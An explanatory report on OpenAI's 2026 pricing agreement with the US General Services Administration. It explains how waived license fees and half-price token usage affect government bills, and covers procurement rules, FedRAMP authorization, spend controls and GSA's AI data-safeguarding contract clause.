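# OpenAI's agreement with the US General Services Administration: free licenses, half-price usage and cyber defense support for governments

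## What was announced, and what came before it

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI and the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, announced an agreement to lower what federal, state, local and tribal governments pay for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's post that day, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), sets out the main terms. OpenAI waives its fixed monthly license fee, normally $15 per user, and takes 50% off the price of usage. The agreement runs from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 and requires no minimum purchase. Alongside the agreement, OpenAI promised government cyber defenders easier and cheaper access to its models for security work, with training in how to use them.

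The "free access" in the post's subtitle applies only to the license. Governments still pay for usage, at half of OpenAI's list price (the standard commercial price, before any discount). At the normal license fee, ChatGPT accounts for 5,000 employees would cost $900,000 a year, not counting usage. Under the agreement, a government would pay only for what those employees use.

OpenAI measures that spending in tokens, small pieces of text that are often parts of words. It charges for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so summarizing a long report costs more than summarizing a short email. Procurement officials call this consumption-based pricing. Unlike a license fee, which depends on the number of users, the charge depends on how much they use the model.

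OpenAI wrote that about 23 million public employees are now eligible, and that more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under earlier agreements. The 23 million includes everyone whose employer may place an order, whether or not it does.

### The agency, the program and the product

GSA is roughly the federal government's equivalent of a large company's property and purchasing department. In its release on the OpenAI agreement, GSA said it holds about 360 million rentable square feet and oversees more than $126 billion in products and services under federal contracts.

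The agreement is part of OneGov, GSA's program of negotiating one governmentwide price directly with each technology maker. GSA launched it in April 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, a few weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on consolidating federal procurement. Until then the government had bought most commercial technology through resellers, companies that hold a government contract and sell other makers' products through it. Each reseller negotiated with agencies on its own, as Laura Stanton, the acting commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, explained at a webinar covered in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Two agencies could get different prices and terms for the same software. The early OneGov discounts were on conventional business software from companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Oracle. By late August 2026 the program's public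 catalog, GSA's *OneGov IT*, listed 23 discounts, including ones on firewalls, electronic signatures and several rival chatbots.

Most of these discounts reach agencies through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies place their own orders. In the agreement announced in September, GSA agreed on a price with OpenAI but did not buy ChatGPT for the government. According to OpenAI's sign-up page, *A new offer for US government organizations*, each agency places and funds its own order. The $15 "platform fee" on that page is the same charge that OpenAI's post calls a license fee. Neither party put a total value on the agreement, and there was no committed sum to report because no agency has to spend anything.

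Agencies mainly order ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for organizations. It lets customers manage their employees' accounts, and by default OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data. The offer also covers Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, and OpenAI's models themselves.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorizes cloud services as secure enough for government use. GSA specified that the half-price usage also applies to ChatGPT models in FedRAMP-authorized environments. Without that provision, the discount might have been useless to agencies that can put their data only into authorized services.

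Federal websites that describe the agreement may use "SI" as well as "AI". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Giella found departments using both terms, sometimes on the same page (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

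### One dollar per agency

The new prices replaced a far cheaper arrangement. On August 6, 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive branch agencies for a year at $1 per agency, regardless of how many people worked there (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The Washington Examiner reported that the previously contracted price was $191 per user per year, which would have come to $1.91 million a year for a department with 10,000 users (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*).

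For the dollar, agencies also got unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for an additional 60 days, along with features such as Deep Research, which searches the web at length and writes up the results, and Advanced Voice Mode, which lets a user talk with ChatGPT aloud. Some limits presumably applied the rest of the time, but neither party specified them when announcing the deal. OpenAI added introductory training and an online community for government users, and brought in two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, to help agencies use the product. In its own release that August, GSA directed agencies to order through the Multiple Award Schedule and encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead, which several did at similarly nominal prices.

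The ChatGPT offer in GSA's catalog was due to end on September 30, 2026, the last day of the federal fiscal year, as were the trial deals for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. About a month before that date, agencies had little public information about what would follow. GSA did not answer FedScoop's requests for comment on renewal. Carahsoft, a distributor of government technology, stated on its page for the ChatGPT offer that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that pricing was tiered by number of users. At a conference on August 13, Birgit Smeltzer, the director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said that some AI makers had agreed to extend their offers, that others were working on new ones, and that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, 2026).

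In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made a prediction that was closer to the eventual outcome. He told FedScoop that the price was unlikely to stay at $1, and he expected the companies to bring figures to the renewal talks showing how much each agency had used their products and what that use had cost to supply.

The September agreement tied price to use by charging for metered usage, rather than setting a new flat price based on past usage. In GSA's release, Stanton said agencies had wanted to try AI tools before committing to a long acquisition. Stanton called consumption-based access "the next logical step" now that agencies were building the tools into regular operations.

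This is a convincing enough reason for ending the trial, but a weaker one for charging by usage instead of per user. Google's customers were to renew at a per-user fee, according to Carahsoft's page for Gemini. A per-user fee covers idle accounts too, so an agency with thousands of occasional users does better paying by usage. An agency whose staff use ChatGPT all day takes on a bill that grows with their work and has to monitor it, which was unnecessary when the charge was one dollar.

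The 50% discount is off OpenAI's list price, which no agency on the $1 deal was paying. Such an agency pays more than before once its employees use more than a dollar's worth of ChatGPT in a year.

| | August 2025 agreement | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| License | $1 per agency for one year | $0 (normally $15 per user per month) |
| Usage | No separate charge announced; unlimited advanced models for 60 days | 50% off list price |
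| Eligible | Agencies of the federal executive branch | All three federal branches; state, local and tribal governments |
| End date | September 30, 2026 | December 31, 2028 |

GSA described the OpenAI deal as the first agreement in the next phase of its OneGov AI strategy, which suggests that it meant to move other suppliers to usage-based pricing as well. By late October, Anthropic had followed with a 40% discount on token-based usage, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

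### Two announcements on one day

GSA and OpenAI each published an account of the agreement on September 10, but the two don't include all the same items. GSA's account lists half-price usage with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. It also names the eligible governments, which can order directly from OpenAI, through resellers or through supported cloud marketplaces. The agreement also includes training and GSA's own AI terms and conditions, which are meant to help safeguard government data.

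OpenAI confirmed the price and eligibility and added details that GSA left out, including the normal $15 fee and the exact end date. On data, it cited its ChatGPT Enterprise practice of not training on business customers' inputs or outputs, and did not mention GSA's terms. It was more specific about help for buyers, promising usage estimates, spending controls and an expanded Government Academy for training public servants.

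Both GSA and OpenAI say that state, local and tribal governments are eligible, but they present this differently. GSA's release led with the offer to federal agencies and named the other governments only in the list of terms. OpenAI described its agreement with GSA, then wrote that it was "also extending the same offer" to these governments, as if this were the company's own addition. A city attorney might want to know whether the offer to cities is part of the GSA agreement or separate from it, because that could affect which contract covers the city's order.

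OpenAI called the agreement "first-of-its-kind", as it had called the $1 deal a year earlier. The wider eligibility was new for ChatGPT under OneGov but not for the program, since GSA's August catalog already offered every level of government a 50% discount on a data-security service from Everfox.

The two accounts differ most on cyber defense. GSA's release has only a general remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI tools can strengthen cybersecurity. Only OpenAI's post covers Daybreak, the name under which the company gives security workers access to its models. Every government body that OpenAI has verified will get approval for Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, at half the commercial price. Defenders can also request Daybreak Red, a more restricted tier for advanced work, at full price. OpenAI described these terms as "part of our new policy" and connected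 them to a $1 billion worldwide commitment, announced the week before, to subsidized access, training and technical support for frontline defenders.

Reporters also treated the ChatGPT agreement and the Daybreak discount as separate. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, attributed the discount to a separate OpenAI release, and MeriTalk attributed it to the company alone. OpenAI's own post is less clear, because it lists Daybreak Blue in the same bullet list as the license waiver and the 27-month term. It seems more likely that GSA negotiated the price of ChatGPT and OpenAI added the cyber offer independently. OpenAI gave no separate end date for the Daybreak discount, so an agency that wants to count on it through 2028 would be safer getting it written into its own order.

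## What an agency pays

An agency's monthly bill for ChatGPT is the sum of its license fees and its usage charges:

monthly bill = (users × license fee) + (tokens × list price × (1 − discount))

A commercial customer with no negotiated discount pays a $15 license fee and the full list price for usage. Under the agreement, an agency pays no license fee and half the list price for usage.

### Token prices

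The list price in the formula varies by model and by type of token. Input tokens are those a model reads, and output tokens are those it writes. OpenAI charges much less for cached input, which is text its servers have processed recently and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

The rates below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's late-2026 rate card for Enterprise customers who pay by token. The last column shows half the input and output rates. Some models are available only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks that the model does on its own.

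| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Input / output at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (the "Pro" option in Chat) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $5.00 / $25.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Work and Codex only) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.00 / $5.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Work and Codex only) | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
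| GPT-6 Luna (Work and Codex only) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.05 / $0.25 |

Assuming four tokens make about three English words, a 50,000-word report is about 67,000 tokens and a 500-word summary of it is about 670. Summarizing the report with GPT-6.2 Sol costs 14 cents at list price and 7 cents under the agreement, nearly all of it for reading the report. Answering a 200-word email with a reply of the same length costs about a third of a cent at list price.

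Those figures don't include reasoning. Current models often work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI bills that text as output even though the user may see little of it. Users can choose how much reasoning the model does. According to OpenAI's rate card, a higher setting doesn't change the price per token, but it can increase the number of tokens. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before writing the summary, the 14-cent job would cost 24 cents.

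Agents use even more tokens. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and checking the result, and at each step it processes much of what came before. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a basic chatbot query, as Blake reported in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (2026). In an example agent run on OpenAI's help pages, the model reads 100,000 tokens, of which 80,000 are cached, and writes 5,000. At current rates, this run costs just under 10 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol: 4 cents for uncached input, 0.8 cents for cached input and 5 cents for output. The same run costs 39 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable model.

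### From tokens to an invoice

Many ChatGPT Enterprise customers buy a shared pool of credits when they sign their contract and spend it on advanced features. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* distinguishes these contracts from token-based ones, under which the company charges in dollars at the contract's rates. GSA described its discount as 50% off "token-based usage", which fits the second kind. OpenAI invoices token-billed customers monthly and lists usage and license fees on separate lines.

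The difference matters most for simple questions. Customers on credits can use core features such as search and file upload without spending credits. On token-based contracts, OpenAI charges even for Instant, the quick-answer setting, so an agency whose staff ask only occasional questions will now pay very little instead of nothing.

OpenAI also adds surcharges to the token rates for some kinds of use:

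- 10% for use in a FedRAMP environment, and 10% for keeping data processing in a chosen region
- double the normal rate for Fast mode, which returns results sooner in Work and Codex
- triple the normal rate for Ultrafast mode on the GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times on March 1, 2027
- double the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for requests above 272,000 input tokens, except in Codex when the user signs in through ChatGPT
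- $10 per 1,000 web searches and 5 cents per minute of voice conversation, each on top of the tokens used

Federal agencies are the customers most likely to need the FedRAMP environment, which costs 10% more than the standard service. Unless its order waives that surcharge, an agency pays half the FedRAMP price on OpenAI's rate card. This is 55% of the standard price, so the agency saves 45% on usage compared with a company on the standard service.

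### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 1,000 users whose usage in one month would cost $20,000 at list price. That is $20 per user, which would pay for about 200 agent runs of the size described above with GPT-6.2 Sol, or about 50 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

At commercial prices, the agency would pay $15,000 in license fees and $20,000 for usage, a total of $35,000. Under the agreement it pays $10,000, a saving of 71%. With ten times as much usage, the commercial bill would be $215,000 and the agency would pay $100,000, a saving of 53%. The waived license fee is $15,000 in both cases, so the percentage saved falls as usage grows.

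| Monthly usage per user, at list price | Commercial bill per month | Bill under the agreement | Saving | Agreement bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20,000 | $2,500 | 88% | $30,000 |
| $20 | $35,000 | $10,000 | 71% | $120,000 |
| $50 | $65,000 | $25,000 | 62% | $300,000 |
| $200 | $215,000 | $100,000 | 53% | $1,200,000 |

An agency saves a share of its commercial bill equal to 0.5 + 7.5 / (15 + *x*), where *x* is monthly usage per user at list price. The share is always at least 50%, and it is largest for agencies with the least usage per user, which also have the smallest bills per user.

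All of these bills are far higher than the $1 each agency paid under the previous deal. According to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, that dollar bought only a "core" version of the product, and 100 million units counted as unlimited use of advanced models in the first 60 days. Agencies that wanted more could buy packs of credits. An agency that stayed with the core version therefore goes from $1 to a bill in the thousands, while one that was already buying credits has a smaller increase.

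A more useful comparison might be with the contracted price before August 2025, which the Washington Examiner reported as $191 per user per year, or about $16 a month. Half-price usage costs less than that if the average user needs less than about $32 of usage a month at list price. The agency in the $20 example therefore pays less than it would have in early 2025, while the one in the $50 example pays more, though for models that have improved a great deal since then.

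### Whether the list price can change

GSA promised agencies "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing". The discount percentage is fixed for that period, but neither GSA nor OpenAI has publicly committed to holding the list price it applies to. On its rate card, OpenAI refers customers to their own agreements for their rates. Bot Mutiny's *GSA Announces OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on an AI news site, points out that GSA's public documents contain no price per token and do not identify the list price behind the discount. GSA keeps the details of each OneGov offer in a discount sheet that only authenticated government users can download, so a contracting officer may be able to find the missing pricing terms there.

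OpenAI changes its rates. Before releasing GPT-6.2, it listed its top general model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 for input and $50 for output. On the later rate card, GPT-6.2 Astra is $8 and $40. Over the same period, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, from $15 and $75 to $10 and $50, but it labeled the lower price promotional and guaranteed it only through December 31, 2026. It guaranteed the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol only through November 21, 2026, less than two months into the 27-month agreement.

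These changes mostly favored customers, and competition may well keep pushing prices down. According to Blake's summary of its report, McKinsey found that the cost of running a fixed level of AI capability had fallen roughly tenfold a year. An agency that keeps doing the same work with the cheapest adequate model will probably pay less over the term. But no published term of the agreement prevents OpenAI from doubling a model's list price, which would leave agencies paying what companies pay for it now.

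Doubling the number of tokens would have the same effect on the bill, and is far more likely. If the agency with $20,000 of monthly usage gives AI agents some of the work it used to do by asking a model questions, each of those tasks would use five times as many tokens, even at the low end of McKinsey's range.

Choosing a better model can also cancel the discount. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for every kind of token, so an agency that moves a third of its tokens from Sol to Astra doubles its usage bill. Fast mode also doubles the normal rate, so when an employee switches it on, the agency pays the standard list price even after the discount.

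### What the 50% covers

On its sign-up page, OpenAI offers the discount on "eligible first-party usage" but doesn't define the phrase. "First-party" probably means OpenAI's own products and models, as opposed to other companies' software that an agency connects to ChatGPT. It could also mean usage bought directly from OpenAI instead of through a cloud company, but that is less likely because GSA lists cloud marketplaces among the ways to get access under the agreement.

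"Eligible" is harder to interpret. OpenAI has explicitly excluded only Daybreak Red, the restricted cyber tier. But GSA's wording covers only token-based usage, so the discount may not cover charges measured in other units, such as web searches and voice minutes. An hour of voice conversation would cost $3 plus token charges if voice minutes are excluded, or $1.50 plus token charges if they are included. It is also unclear whether agencies pay half of the promotional rate when there is one.

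The largest uncertainty may be whether the offer covers the API, which lets an agency's own software send requests to OpenAI's models. A benefits agency might use it to sort thousands of letters overnight without anyone opening ChatGPT. OpenAI's sign-up page lists "OpenAI models" in the offer alongside ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, which suggests that API use counts. But GSA refers to "ChatGPT models", and OpenAI prices and bills the API separately from ChatGPT. An agency planning such a system should get the API rate in writing, since automated work can easily use more tokens than the agency's whole staff.

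### Most-favored pricing

According to Bot Mutiny, GSA's OneGov page lists "most-favored pricing protections" for the ChatGPT agreement, which could protect agencies from paying more than other customers. The page also lists a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings, and a progress review after one year. None of these terms was in GSA's press release.

A most-favored-customer clause generally obliges a seller to give the buyer a price at least as good as the one comparable customers get. Large companies negotiate discounts too, and a bank that spends tens of millions of dollars a year with OpenAI probably pays less than list price, so 50% off list might be much less than 50% off the bank's price. If the bank got 60% off list, a strong clause would entitle agencies to 60% off as well.

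The protection's strength depends on wording that neither party has made public. It would be weak if "comparable customers" meant only other governments, or if GSA had to find and request a better price itself. GSA would also need to know what OpenAI charges others, but the reported duty to provide data covers only usage and cost savings. Even a strong clause would not protect against a general price increase, because it only compares the government's price with other customers' prices.

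### Can agencies predict the bill?

OpenAI promised public servants "cost predictability" in its announcement. Gartner, a consultancy that advises large technology buyers, said usage-based pricing in general makes costs hard to predict because suppliers are not open enough about how they calculate and bill token use. Wilkinson reported this when GSA announced its similar agreement with Anthropic. In the June 2026 release that Wilkinson cited, Gartner predicted that the cost of AI coding would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

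Gartner's complaint about openness is only partly fair to OpenAI, which publishes its rates and the formula for combining them. But the number of tokens a task will use is unpredictable. An employee who asks an agent to find the error in a spreadsheet can't know whether it will take three steps or 40. The forecast about developers has little relevance to most public employees, who write no code, but is more relevant to an agency that plans to use Codex heavily.

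Wilkinson also reported a different concern from Tracy Woo, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose that 950 of an agency's 1,000 users each need $5 of usage a month at list price, and the other 50 run agents all day and need $500 each. At the agreement's half price, the monthly bill is $14,875, and the 50 heavy users account for 84% of it. If another 50 users start running agents as heavily, the bill rises to about $27,000. An agency could not reliably predict this from average usage in a small pilot, especially if the pilot included none of the heavy users or too many of them.

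OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that agencies can control what they spend and don't have to commit to anything. There is no minimum purchase, so an agency that overestimates its needs loses nothing, which is an advantage over buying a large pool of credits in advance. The company has also promised usage estimates, spend controls and guidance on managing cloud costs. The estimates would come from the seller, so an agency would do well to check them against its own records. Agencies that used ChatGPT under the $1 deal have a year of experience to draw on, but they may need to be careful when using it to estimate token costs. OpenAI used to charge for chat by model and number of messages, and it warns customers moving to token billing not to assume a generic exchange rate between credits and dollars.

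The spend controls are more substantial. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes two main ones. The first is a monthly limit for each user, which an administrator can set for everyone, for a group or for one person. A personal limit overrides a group limit, which overrides the general one. Someone in several groups gets the highest of those groups' limits. The second is a monthly dollar budget for the agency's whole ChatGPT workspace. When spending reaches the budget, metered features can pause until the next reset or until someone with authority raises the budget.

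An agency probably needs both a workspace budget and per-user limits. With only a workspace budget, the 50 heavy users in the example could use up the money by the middle of the month and leave the other 950 without ChatGPT. With only a $10 limit per user, the bill for 1,000 users could never go much above $10,000, but the agency would block its most active staff while most of the allowance went unused. Fairly generous personal limits under a firm total would be sensible. Administrators can also restrict who gets access to Astra, which may save more than any limit on the cheaper models. They have to check every role a person holds, though, because a role that allows Astra overrides one that blocks it.

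These controls have gaps that could catch a busy administrator out:

- The workspace has no budget cap until someone sets one.
- Alerts tell administrators about spending but do not stop it.
- The budget covers ChatGPT only, so API spending needs its own limit.
- A task that starts under a user's limit can finish slightly over it.
- The periods for user limits, the workspace budget and the invoice may differ.

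Agencies coming from the $1 deal have particular reason to be careful. If a workspace used credits, its cap on extra spending does not become a dollar budget when it moves to token billing. An agency that carefully controlled its credit packs in September could therefore have started October with no overall cap.

GSA seems to expect agencies to manage their own AI usage. On its *Buy SI* web page, GSA advises agencies buying AI to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly, because costs "can grow quickly" otherwise. Someone has to read those reports and judge whether the heavy users are doing valuable work. According to OODA Loop's summary of coverage of OpenAI's new controls, analysts cautioned that the controls show what AI use costs but not what benefit it brings.

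### Working with a fixed yearly budget

The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from spending more than Congress has appropriated, so an unexpected bill can put an agency in breach of the law. A workspace budget removes most of that risk. An agency that has $120,000 for the year can set a cap of $10,000 a month, keep a small reserve for tasks that run over, and be fairly sure that its ChatGPT spending won't exceed its funds.

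The cap works less well when demand is uneven. Suppose staff at a tax agency would use $6,000 a month for nine months and $22,000 in each of three busy months, for a total of $120,000. Equal monthly caps of $10,000 would block $36,000 of usage in the busy months and leave $36,000 unspent over the rest of the year. An administrator can fix this by changing the cap from month to month, but that requires the kind of forecast that Gartner considers difficult.

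It also doesn't stop usage from growing. If the agency's half-price usage doubles from $10,000 to $20,000 a month, its $120,000 lasts six months without a cap. With a cap of $10,000 a month and steady use, the money runs out halfway through each month. Because OpenAI bills even quick answers on token-based contracts, the resulting pause could take away most of what employees use ChatGPT for. That is tolerable when staff use ChatGPT to polish emails, but much less so when a benefits office relies on it to process claims. Such an office would want a separate allowance for essential work, or a cheaper model to fall back on.

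According to Blake, McKinsey advises agencies to set hard spending limits and to forecast at the prices they will pay after the subsidies end. For ChatGPT, such forecasts become pressing for the federal fiscal year from October 2028 through September 2029, because the agreement covers only the first three months. If nothing replaces the agreement and commercial terms stay the same, the agency in the example would pay $10,000 a month through December 2028 and $35,000 a month after that. Its bill for the year would be $345,000, nearly three times the $120,000 it paid the year before, for the same amount of work. Agencies will start preparing their budget requests for that year in 2027, probably before they know what OpenAI will charge when the agreement ends.

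## How federal agencies order, and what protects their data

OpenAI's agreement with GSA sets prices, but each agency has to place an order under federal purchasing rules, pay for it from its own budget and approve the product's security before any employee can use ChatGPT at the new rates. Some uses also need a separate risk review.

Suppose a federal safety agency wants 300 inspectors to use ChatGPT to summarize long case files so they can quickly find earlier violations at a site. The files contain companies' confidential information and injured workers' names.

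### From a need to an order

On its buying page, GSA advises agencies to start with the problem they need to solve, not with a product. It recommends testing a tool with a small group of users and measuring the results before a large purchase. It also notes that an agency may already have access to AI through its existing software or cloud platform, in which case the inspectors may not need ChatGPT.

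GSA tells buyers to involve their heads of information technology, AI, data, information security and privacy. Presumably, the safety agency's privacy officer would ask about the injured workers' names, and its data officer would ask where OpenAI stores the files.

The agency then chooses whether to buy directly from OpenAI, through a reseller or through a supported cloud marketplace. A cloud marketplace is an online store run by a cloud company, where an agency can typically add software to its existing cloud bill. GSA did not name the supported marketplaces.

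Most early orders probably go through resellers. In late November 2026, GSA was still telling agencies interested in ChatGPT Enterprise to contact one. GSA explains in its FAQ that many early OneGov offers use resellers because it is still setting up direct contracts with the products' makers. It intends the governmentwide price to be the same whether an agency buys directly or through a reseller. The two routes differ more in paperwork and support, since a reseller may also help with setup and security.

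Agencies must still seek competition even when a price has already been negotiated. According to GSA, OneGov orders must follow subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs orders from the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies have to obtain quotes, document that sellers had a fair opportunity, and follow any spending thresholds or approval rules of their own.

Although only OpenAI makes ChatGPT, several resellers can compete for the same order by quoting different prices and offering different support. GSA also allows agencies to negotiate further on individual orders. The safety agency should be able to explain why it chose ChatGPT over the rival chatbots in GSA's catalog, which is easier if it tested more than one.

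For a small pilot, the purchasing and approval process may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. If each inspector summarizes ten 50,000-word files a month with GPT-6.2 Sol, and the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each file, the agency pays about $400 a month at half price, or less than $5,000 a year. This includes the 10% surcharge for the FedRAMP version. Federal employees can usually buy up to $15,000 of goods or services without competing quotes, often with a government purchase card. GSA says that agencies can still use these cards for small purchases, although it designed OneGov mainly for larger ones. An agency that pays by card would still need security approval.

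A contractor may be able to place the order instead. If the safety agency pays a company to process its case files, it can authorize that company in writing to order at OneGov prices, provided this supports the contract and is in the government's interest.

The agency has to estimate its usage and set aside enough money for the period the order covers, no matter who places the order. GSA's Office of Centralized Acquisition Services can help agencies plan and carry out these purchases.

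### FedRAMP and the authority to operate

FedRAMP sorts cloud services into Low, Moderate and High levels, based on whether a breach could do limited, serious or severe harm. The safety agency's case files would probably need a service rated at least Moderate. The Defense Department uses its own scale, where Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers especially sensitive unclassified information and some national security systems.

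In late November, OpenAI gave the following status for its government products. AWS GovCloud is part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive US government work and similar uses.

| Product | Highest FedRAMP level | IL5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT FedRAMP | Moderate | No |
| OpenAI API FedRAMP | Moderate | No |
| OpenAI API in AWS GovCloud | High | Yes |
| Codex in AWS GovCloud | High | Yes |

OpenAI's table does not include the standard commercial version of ChatGPT Enterprise. The offer uses the name "ChatGPT Enterprise", so a buyer could order the wrong version. The safety agency should specify ChatGPT FedRAMP in its order and check that the features its inspectors tested are available in that version. Both of OpenAI's own FedRAMP products qualified through FedRAMP 20x, a newer authorization process that relies more on automated evidence and less on long written documentation.

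An agency that needs High authorization has fewer choices. It can use OpenAI's models or Codex in AWS GovCloud, but neither is the ChatGPT that most office workers know. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Gov, which an agency hosts itself in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI recommends it for sensitive work but does not include it in the table, presumably because its authorization depends on the agency's Azure environment.

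It is unclear whether the discount extends to these options. GSA announced the half-price terms for FedRAMP-authorized environments, which could include one run by Amazon. But Amazon may bill for models on its own servers at its own rates, and such usage may not count as "first-party". Buying ChatGPT through a cloud marketplace doesn't settle this, because the marketplace may only handle payment while OpenAI runs the service. An agency that needs High authorization should ask for a written price before assuming it will save 50%.

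Before an agency can use a FedRAMP-authorized product, a senior official there must also grant an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the risk of running a particular system with particular information. The FedRAMP review covers what OpenAI does, including how it encrypts data and responds to break-ins. The safety agency itself has to examine who gets an account, which files they may upload, and whether ChatGPT can reach other agency systems. An inspector's stolen password could expose the case files even if OpenAI's servers were perfectly secure.

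GSA encourages agencies to build on authorities to operate that others have already granted, to avoid repeating work. GSA itself approved ChatGPT Enterprise in 2025 through a process it calls Authority to Use, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1*. The safety agency could draw on that review but would still have to decide about its own files. It should also check the review's date and which version it covered, because OpenAI has since added many features, including agents that can act on files as well as read them.

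GSA requires cloud providers to be FedRAMP-authorized "or in the process" of becoming so. Agencies can therefore adopt new products before they are authorized, but they have less independent evidence to base that decision on.

### What OpenAI promises about data

The safety agency would rely on OpenAI's promise not to train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' data. Without that promise, confidential details from a case file could influence a later model and conceivably appear in its answers to someone else.

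The promise covers only training. OpenAI still has to process the file and may store it for some time. The company also says agencies keep the protections "associated with the eligible services they choose", so the protections may vary by product. An agency that adds Codex or the API to its order should check the data terms for each.

A company's standard terms also protect an agency less than a clause in the agency's own contract. OpenAI can revise its standard terms for new customers at any time, while a contract clause usually changes only if both sides agree. The AI terms and conditions that GSA included in the agreement should give agencies this stronger contractual protection.

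### Are those terms GSA's AI clause?

GSA did not say what these terms were. They are very probably its contract clause on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, sets basic rules for protecting data in AI systems built on LLMs. The file name of the first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), ends in "Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions". When the final version came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "GSA's final AI terms and conditions", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

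GSA announced the OpenAI agreement on September 10, when it had published only drafts of the clause, and issued the final text on September 28. The agreement may have included the June draft, or GSA may have meant whatever wording it eventually adopted. A contracting officer can find out which version applies by reading the contract behind the order. The version matters because GSA changed several of the duties between June and September.

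### What the clause requires

The final clause covers government purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, so it applies to ChatGPT. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the Washington law firm Wiley.

The June draft defined "government data" broadly, as everything the government enters into the model and everything the model produces under the contract, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm. The case files and their summaries would both count. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft gave the government ownership of this data and prohibited contractors from using it to train or fine-tune models. Neither Wiley's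 list of changes nor FedScoop's coverage mentions GSA dropping this prohibition, so the final clause probably still contains it.

The final version adds protection for "government usage context", meaning records that are created by the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, if the safety agency's account showed a sudden rise in questions about one brand of crane, the billing records alone might reveal an unannounced investigation, even to someone who could not read the questions. This protection is especially relevant to this agreement because OpenAI has to measure usage in order to charge for it.

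The contractor has several other duties, which Wiley and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described:

- It must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause.
- It must give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that makes the model notably more biased, less safe or less accurate.
- It may share government data with hosting, support and security providers only as far as the contract requires.
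- It must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete.
- It must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the customer sets up the model.

The government may run its own automated tests of the model and may suspend its use at any time. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the order's value. For orders as small as the inspectors' pilot, that might not cover much of the cost of moving to another tool.

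The clause described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives the buyer notice when a supplier replaces a model, and access to the new model so the buyer can test it. This could be one of the clause's more useful provisions for ChatGPT customers, because OpenAI often replaces its models. A new model might write better summaries on average but leave out the dates of earlier violations. The safety agency could catch this by running both models on the same 50 files before OpenAI retires the old one.

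The clause overrides any conflicting terms in a supplier's terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. An agency inspector who clicks "accept" on a new OpenAI policy would not give up the agency's rights under the clause.

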